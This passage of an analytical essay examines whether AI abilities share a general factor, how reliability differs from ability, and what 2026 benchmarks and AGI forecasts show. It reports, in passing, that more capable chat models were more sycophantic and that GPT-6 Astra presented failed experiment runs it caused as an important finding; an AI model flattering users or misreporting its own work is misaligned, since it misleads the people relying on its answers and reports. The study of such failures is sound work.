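The only positive loadings that fit the table are 0.97 for advanced mathematics and about 0.825 for each of the other two tests. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives their correlation, so 0.97 × 0.825 is 0.80 and 0.825 × 0.825 is 0.68. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance, or spread in scores, that the factor accounts for. The shares are 94%, 68% and 68%, which average 77%.

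We can usually find three loadings that match three correlations, so a good fit is weak evidence for a general factor. Adding a fourth test, American history, is more informative. American history correlates at 0.78 with advanced mathematics and 0.67 with word problems, which gives it a loading of about 0.81. If the tests shared only the general factor, the two history tests would correlate at about 0.67. They correlate at 0.97, so they also share something else, perhaps historical knowledge or the skill of reading long passages.

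### Intelligence or achievement

Every pair of tests in the full set was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded near-copies, since these could have inflated the result. They also expected to find four narrower factors from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

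The strength of the pattern depends on which models and tests researchers choose. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another study in which the average correlation was 0.56.

A general factor is also a property of a group of systems, and it requires no minimum level of ability. A group of very weak models would have a strong general factor if the slightly better ones were slightly better at everything. Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean this pattern of correlations instead of a human level of ability. Under that definition, AGI could exist among systems that fail almost every test, which is far from what most people mean by the term.

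Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and say it is unclear whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. A student who has crammed for 12 exams may do well in all of them and still be lost on an unfamiliar problem. Ilić and Gignac's tests were all verbal, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and two of the three meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems were really mathematics tests. Similar tests tend to correlate, but that probably doesn't fully explain the strong general factor, because even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. One would also expect a strong factor if developers had simply trained some models on more material in every subject, and Chollet would not count that as intelligence.

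### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) suggests that the general factor may be weakening. Krakauer used a closely related method on four well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and grouped the models by release date.

| Release period | Models | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
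| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but with only four models, the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor. The tests may also have become too easy for the leading models. Once these models approach the maximum score, the differences between their scores are small, and correlations can fall without specialisation.

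Epoch AI, a research group, provides better evidence of specialisation among the strongest models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI gives models more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. At its core is a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a score for one subject by keeping the estimates of *a* and *D* and recalculating *C* from that subject's benchmarks alone.

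In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports that Astra had the highest overall score. It reached 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also set a record in mathematics, with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, and the overall ranking would mislead a company that wanted a model to write software.

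The difference between the two companies seems to be lasting. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the reverse of Astra's profile in most generations of Anthropic's models, although the gap in mathematics had narrowed to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The overall ranking has changed since Lee's comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two newer models as the leaders.

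Six points is still small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even in software engineering, Astra performs like a model 14 points above GPT-5. So the general score predicts a good deal about how a model will do in each subject, but it can easily rank two closely matched models in the wrong order.

More seriously, the index cannot reveal a weakness that all models share, because Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models' own scores. If every model were very bad at remembering last week's conversations, a test of that would count as very difficult, and no model would look uneven because of it. The subject scores also cannot show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

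### Abilities that grow together

Even a strong correlation between two abilities does not show that improving one will improve the other. Suppose a company trains three models, each with ten times the computing power of the last and with more text on every subject. They score 20, 45 and 70 in mathematics, and 30, 55 and 80 in history. The scores are perfectly correlated because the added computing power and text improve both. But if the company then gives the third model extra training in mathematics alone, its history score may stay at 80. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

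Computing power does seem to play the part of age. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each model. Among base models, which have had no further training for conversation, the score had a 96.5% correlation with the computing used in training. Krakauer notes that this kind of progress inflates correlations when a sample includes models from several years, because later models are better at everything. Models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks.

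Forecasters can often rely on a correlation between abilities even if it comes only from a shared cause. As long as companies improve all abilities at once, a high score in mathematics will keep predicting high scores elsewhere, whether or not mathematical ability helps with anything else. The prediction becomes unreliable when a developer works on one ability alone, as may happen in an effort to reduce hallucination.

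### Training on mathematics alone

To find out whether one ability helps another, researchers have to change one and measure the others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, further training on mathematics problems only.

They used two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, after the researchers removed those with wrong answers. They ran the fine-tuning once with solutions that included long reasoning and once with solutions that did not.

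| Test (% correct) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Recognising hallucinations | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

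Reinforcement learning and imitation of long reasoning raised the mathematics score by almost the same amount. But the model trained with reinforcement learning also improved at coding and at recognising hallucinations, while the model trained by imitation got worse at both and lost much of its ability to follow instructions. The gain in mathematics alone could not have predicted whether these other abilities would improve or decline.

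Huan and colleagues think the difference depends on how much each method changes the model's existing behavior. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word predictions much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, it mainly affected words that carry the logic of an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. One interpretation is that a model rewarded for its own successful attempts learns to make better use of skills it already has, some of which are useful elsewhere. A model that copies another's solutions may pick up a writing style that interferes with other kinds of tasks.

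The amount of transfer is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they report a ratio of 29% on tests that need little reasoning. The ratio would be about 5% without one test of conversational question answering, on which the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

Some of the largest gains may not reflect transfer. A base model has had little practice answering questions in the format a test requires, and almost any further training could help with that. The planning scores fit this explanation, because they rose by nearly the same very large amount in all three trained versions, however badly those versions did elsewhere.

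Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published reasoning models from other developers. In most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not spread to other areas, and models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better than those trained by imitation. This agrees with the experiment, although the published models differed in many other ways. Together, the results support a moderate version of the first-step objection. A gain in one subject can spread, but a benchmark score does not show whether it has. To find out, one has to know how the developer achieved the gain or test the model on something else.

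### Which reliability tests rise with capability

The study by Ren and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether a gain in reliability is a sign of generality. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and extracted a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variance in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various tests of safety and reliability. In the table, 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety or reliability test. The two calibration measures are compared with accuracy on a multiple-choice exam instead of the capability score.

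| Test | What a better score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Brier score | Confidence close to the actual outcomes | 95.5% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| ANLI | Answering questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Answering despite typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
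| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. They were concerned about "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety. The same correlations can also help show whether a gain on one benchmark predicts gains elsewhere. A model that does much better on TruthfulQA has probably improved at many other things, but a lower calibration error is very weak evidence about its other abilities.

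The large difference between the two measures of calibration comes from their formulas. In simplified form,

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

where the average runs over the model's different levels of confidence, and lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration errors are zero. But the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the second 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The second looks better only because it knows more. This also affects the Princeton study of agents, whose main measure of predictability was based on the Brier score, so some of the improvement it found in the more accurate agents was built into the measure.

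Robustness also rose with capability on some tests and not on others. More capable models coped better with typos and rewording, but scores on AdvGLUE, which tests this, correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the same kinds of question without any tampering (61.7%), so AdvGLUE mostly measured whether a model could answer the questions at all. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, whether people wrote the prompts, another language model wrote them, or an automatic search found strings of text that break a model's safeguards.

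Sycophancy is the clearest case against applying these correlations mechanically. The more capable chat models of 2024 were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If a company then trained a model to stop doing this, it would be wrong to infer from the correlation that the model had become less capable. The correlation describes what happened when developers made models larger and trained them for longer, so it does not predict the effect of training aimed at one behavior. The same caution applies to TruthfulQA, where a developer could raise a model's score by teaching it the truth about a few hundred popular myths.

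These figures may be out of date, since they come from models released by 2024. But the Princeton team's newer agents show a similar division. Their accuracy correlated strongly with overall reliability but only weakly with consistency of outcomes.

OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show how risky it is to generalise from just one of them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Astra was also better at long office tasks, although it presented its work less well, and it did far better on ARC-AGI-3. In that release, the lower hallucination rate did accompany broader progress. GPT-6.2 Astra then improved on ARC-AGI-3 again, but its hallucination rate was 59%. Artificial Analysis had revised its questions in between, so the increase may not be real, but the second release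 still gave no sign that hallucination rates and ARC-AGI-3 scores improve together.

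## How the strongest systems of 2026 fare across real work

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with record scores in mathematics, computer use and cybersecurity. Live Science reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He went further in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

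Huang had already announced AGI in March of that year (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). In his September post, he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's campus in Texas, and he congratulated a customer that had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (The Next Web, 2026).

Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Brockman did acknowledge that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined had not come, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports.

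Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply but agrees with Huang's conclusion. Forrester's analysts judged Astra by its ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. They conceded that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision, but still classed it as an early, "competent" form of AGI. Marcus's definition requires human-level reliability, so those concessions would be enough for him to reject the label.

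### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It started from the premise that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

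According to Diario TI, the Society separated direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design.

Among the direct tests, Astra succeeded most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, where it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical successful player. It did much worse on office work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step business processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark for AGI.

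The Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra an AGI. This cautious verdict is fair, because Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested. Later tests can also provide results that were missing. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, and Astra scored 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

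The comparison also depends on what counts as one system. Days after the AGI statements, OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The Society therefore did not credit Astra with the discovery.

OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" that outperform people, which might be read to include several different models assembled by a company. But if an employee has to decide which model gets which job, part of the general ability belongs to the employee. Fable 5.2, by contrast, coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days to write a prototype operating system, and it divided up the work without human help. It seems reasonable to credit the model with that work.

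### Ten tasks from a bet

The Society also included ten tasks that Marcus drew on in his reply to Huang. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen them for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The table pairs each task with the closest result from autumn 2026. The hallucination score and the first description of Astra's coding and legal skills come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The later legal result comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

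| Task | Closest result | System |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | – | – |
| Do the same for a new novel | – | – |
| Write short biographies without hallucinations | 4.2% on an internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | More than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate on a test where an invented citation scores zero | GPT-6.2 Astra |
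| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | An operating system that boots on a laptop | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | – | – |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | – | – |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | The Navier–Stokes proof | Internal OpenAI model |
| Turn written proofs into formal ones | The formal version of that proof | GPT-6 Astra |

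None of these results shows that an AI has completed a task as Marcus and Brundage worded it. An operating system can boot and still have bugs, and the ARC games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Formal proofs look closest to done, while the two tasks that call for prize-winning writing look furthest away. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #196* that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. The results in the table also come from four different models, so adding them up would overstate what any one model can do.

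Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. That is true of the book, the screenplay and the discovery, which very few people could manage. Passing requires eight of the ten tasks, so a system must complete at least one of these three, and almost every person would fail. The test is therefore a poor minimum standard for AGI. However, Marcus and Brundage proposed it as strong evidence, and a system can be generally intelligent without providing evidence that strong.

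### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients had paid for. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to hand in a finished product. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the professional's version. The main score gives no partial credit.

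In the first results, a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the work of the best agent, Manus, and 0.8% of the work of Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* suggests that these first tests probably understated what the models could do. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that by mid-2026 the top score was still only 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The model that Huang and Brockman had in mind therefore failed about four projects in five, and Claude Fable 5.2, released two months later, succeeded about twice as often.

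Sehwag, one of the index's researchers, told HCAMag that "the keyword is reliability", because agents could complete parts of a project but seldom all of it. Under the compounding formula, better reliability could in principle explain the recent jump. If every project had 100 steps and one error spoiled it, a success rate of 4.17% would mean about 3.1 errors per 100 steps. Reducing these to 0.9 would raise the success rate to 41%.

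But new abilities could have produced the same rise. In the first round, 45.6% of the failures involved work below professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. A missing file may be a slip, but poor animation more likely means that the agent cannot animate well, and doing each step more consistently would not help. In Sehwag's example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, the agent may have misread a number once, or it may be unable to keep measurements consistent across a drawing.

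Even a very high score would leave much of what employees do untested. Epoch AI points out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. It expects success on such tests to move professionals toward delegating work to AI, but does not expect AI to replace them entirely.

### Tasks from Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI's staff have also tried to automate their own work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI his tasks in February, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how the organisation gave six models 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the background themselves and use the same kinds of tools as employees. Reviewers marked the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

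In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had made it. They also caution that 65% does not mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

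The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it put too much information in its chart, while a human designer made a clean one.

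Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch's overall capability index.

This result is slightly less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October test. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and the staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, it may remain true for a long time that no system meets the standard, even as AI takes over more of the office's work. The chart task is also a good example of reliability causing progress, since staff could hand it over once a good result was likely enough on the first try, even though they still could not hand over anyone's whole job.

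### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

The companies' own records cover the tasks employees actually ask agents to do, whereas tests use tasks that somebody has selected. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for January to July, and in November it extended them with more detail and a revised method. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses both companies' data to argue that popular charts of AI progress are badly misleading.

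His case rests on finding 80% horizons of only a few minutes at both companies. Extending METR's trend gives horizons more than 30 times as long, and *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, gives horizons more than 100 times as long. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected, since a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong and so leaves out the messier ones.

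Epoch's results support this explanation, as does METR's November finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. The size of the gap is less certain, even after allowing for METR's use of people who are new to a project. Forecasters calculate the longer horizons in the comparison, which nobody has measured, from Epoch's capability index, using a rule that five more points double the 80% horizon. They derived the rule from earlier models, and METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, so it is hard to check whether the rule still holds.

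The claim about slow growth has a different weakness, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and completes half of all four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 77 minutes. If 15% of requests also fail regardless of length, perhaps because the agent cannot get into the right database, it must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 21 minutes. If the share of these failures then rises to 17.5% while the agent improves enough to complete half of the remaining eight-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is still 21 minutes.

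The share could rise simply because researchers trust a better agent with vaguer requests. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures to account for such requests and reports that the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions, but a small error in the adjustment can hide a large improvement.

OpenAI's figures show that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Naam is right that a manager cannot assume agents will dependably complete jobs as long as their benchmark horizon. But the records are much weaker evidence that the agents' underlying abilities have grown slowly, and his 80% figure alone cannot distinguish slow growth in ability from a lack of reliability.

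### Why the agents failed

An agent may fail at a real task because it made a slip, because it did not know something about the workplace, or because it could not do that kind of work. Another attempt often corrects a slip, and better access to files and people can supply a missing fact, but neither will help an agent that lacks the ability.

Few of these studies report repeated attempts at the same task. Such attempts helped METR separate slips from missing abilities in its tests of GPT-5. OpenAI does report them for SRE-Bench, where a model has to figure out how a finished program works without seeing its source code.

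| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts | Expected within four if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |

The last column is calculated from the first. Sol never solved 31.3% of the tasks. Those tasks account for about 70% of its failures on a single attempt, so most of its failures look like missing ability. Astra eventually solved nearly every task, so its remaining failures were almost all on tasks it could solve, which is a problem of reliability. The improvement from Sol to Astra was therefore mainly a gain in ability.

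That pattern may not hold for office work. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. This figure shows an employer how much of the work is dependable. But to find out why the model did not always get the others right, we would also need to know what share it got wrong all five times.

Models' lack of knowledge about the setting shows most clearly in AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis. It gives models projects that would take several weeks, with the necessary facts scattered across thousands of messages, emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the projects. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable work. Stronger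 ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources.

Even here the cause is not entirely clear, because the facts were in the files. A new employee who had never seen the email about a client's budget would lack knowledge, but one who had every email and failed to connect two of them would lack a skill or have made a one-off mistake. The cause of Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is unclear for the same reason. The model started without knowledge of Epoch's style, but it had plenty of examples and did not learn from them.

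Astra's pilot experiment is the best candidate for a failure caused by a missing ability. Setting the text limit too low could be a one-time slip, but treating the resulting blank answers as a discovery is a failure of scientific judgment, and a more consistent Astra might make the same mistake every time. Mowshowitz finds a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI had described the first Astra as better than earlier models at interpreting unclear instructions, so this ability may not improve steadily with each release.

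One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. When asked to start a business, Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for its first issues. The essay finds that the model's remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. If so, gains in reliability will explain less of the best models' future progress.

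The published evidence does not show what percentage of failures each cause explains. The Remote Labor Index groups failures by what was wrong with the product, Epoch gives examples, and the companies' records mix all three causes. Slips clearly account for some failures and poor judgment for others, but most individual cases could have more than one explanation.

### Why mathematics looks so different

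Astra failed most freelance projects, but it also produced new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on close pairs of primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had not changed in over 80 years.

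Part of the explanation is that mathematicians need only one success, because a proof checker can discard the failures. Most office work has no such checker. Suppose a model produces an acceptable market report on one attempt in 20. If a manager needs half an hour to judge each report, finding a good one will take about ten hours on average, which may be longer than it would take to write one. A mathematician using a model that was equally unreliable at proofs would lose only computing time.

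Checking also makes it safe to improve a result. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. The checker can confirm that the short version still proves the theorem. If an agent cut a legal contract by the same proportion, a lawyer would have to work out what was missing.

But retrying works only if the model has some chance of success. GPT-2 could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis in any number of attempts, so the discoveries of 2026 show great ability, though they show less about breadth. A company can try its models on hundreds of open problems and publish the ones they solve, while an employee has to handle whatever work comes in.

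## What a reliability result should change in a forecast of AGI

Forecasts of AGI can give similar dates for very different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes six events that people mean by AI "timelines", from the first system with some particular ability to the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A gain in reliability could bring one of these events much closer without bringing another any closer. A forecaster therefore has to specify the event before deciding how much a reliability result should change the forecast.

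### Similar dates for different events

Shane Legg forecasts what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of it by 2028 and thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he put the chance before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

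Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI is much harder to meet. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him in January describing a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". It would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and Hassabis added physical intelligence. He expected this in five to ten years. By May he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition but expects no AGI this decade, so they disagree about the evidence.

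Legg and Hassabis disagree more than they seem to. Legg also defines full AGI, which includes developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and this is close to Hassabis's definition of AGI. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. If minimal AGI arrived at the start of 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, while Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029.

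Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast two other events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts changed most in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

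An AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task can also do what most people typically do, so it cannot be more likely than minimal AGI to arrive by a given date. Someone who gives the expert-level system a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must therefore give minimal AGI at least 65%. Giving both exactly 65% would mean expecting that either both arrive before 2028 or neither does.

### Where reliability enters the criteria

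Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has two AGI questions with written criteria. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

- "reliably" pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding;
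- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question requires a machine that can pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. According to Longterm Wiki, it also requires at least 75% in every subject of a broad academic exam and 90% on average, and at least 90% on a coding benchmark with one attempt per problem.

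| Forecast | Reliability requirement | Latest estimate, with its date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | Testers find no weak point after months of searching | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% (November 2026) |
| Hassabis, all human cognitive abilities | More consistency than today, with no figure | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | "Reliably" pass one test; 90% on another | October 2027 (October 2025) |
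| Metaculus, general AI | 90% average and 75% minimum on an exam; 90% on coding at the first attempt | September 2032 (March 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | No separate figure; better than top experts | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |

The percentages in the Metaculus questions are mostly accuracy thresholds. An agent with 90% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 0.64 to 1 on the Princeton formula and would pass regardless. The single-attempt rule is stricter, because an agent cannot make up for a failure by trying again.

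The easier question requires less reliability than the word "reliably" suggests. Its early version doesn't define the word, and a single demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developer can settle the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. An improvement from 88% to 91% on the language test could therefore decide this forecast, but a further improvement to 99% wouldn't affect it. Legg's test demands more reliability, because determined testers can find the failures of a system that fails unpredictably.

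The Metaculus estimates in the table predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think now. They also change a lot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the estimate for the easier question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in a year. By late October 2025, the estimate on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 17 October 2027.

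### Hallucination and continual learning as separate obstacles

A forecaster can also divide AGI into abilities and identify which ones are missing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) does this using the ten-ability scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored 57. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

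They sort the remaining problems by the size of the advance each needs. The smallest is ordinary research and engineering, followed by a "standard breakthrough", such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and then a paradigm shift on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They think ordinary work will be enough for everything except continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training ends.

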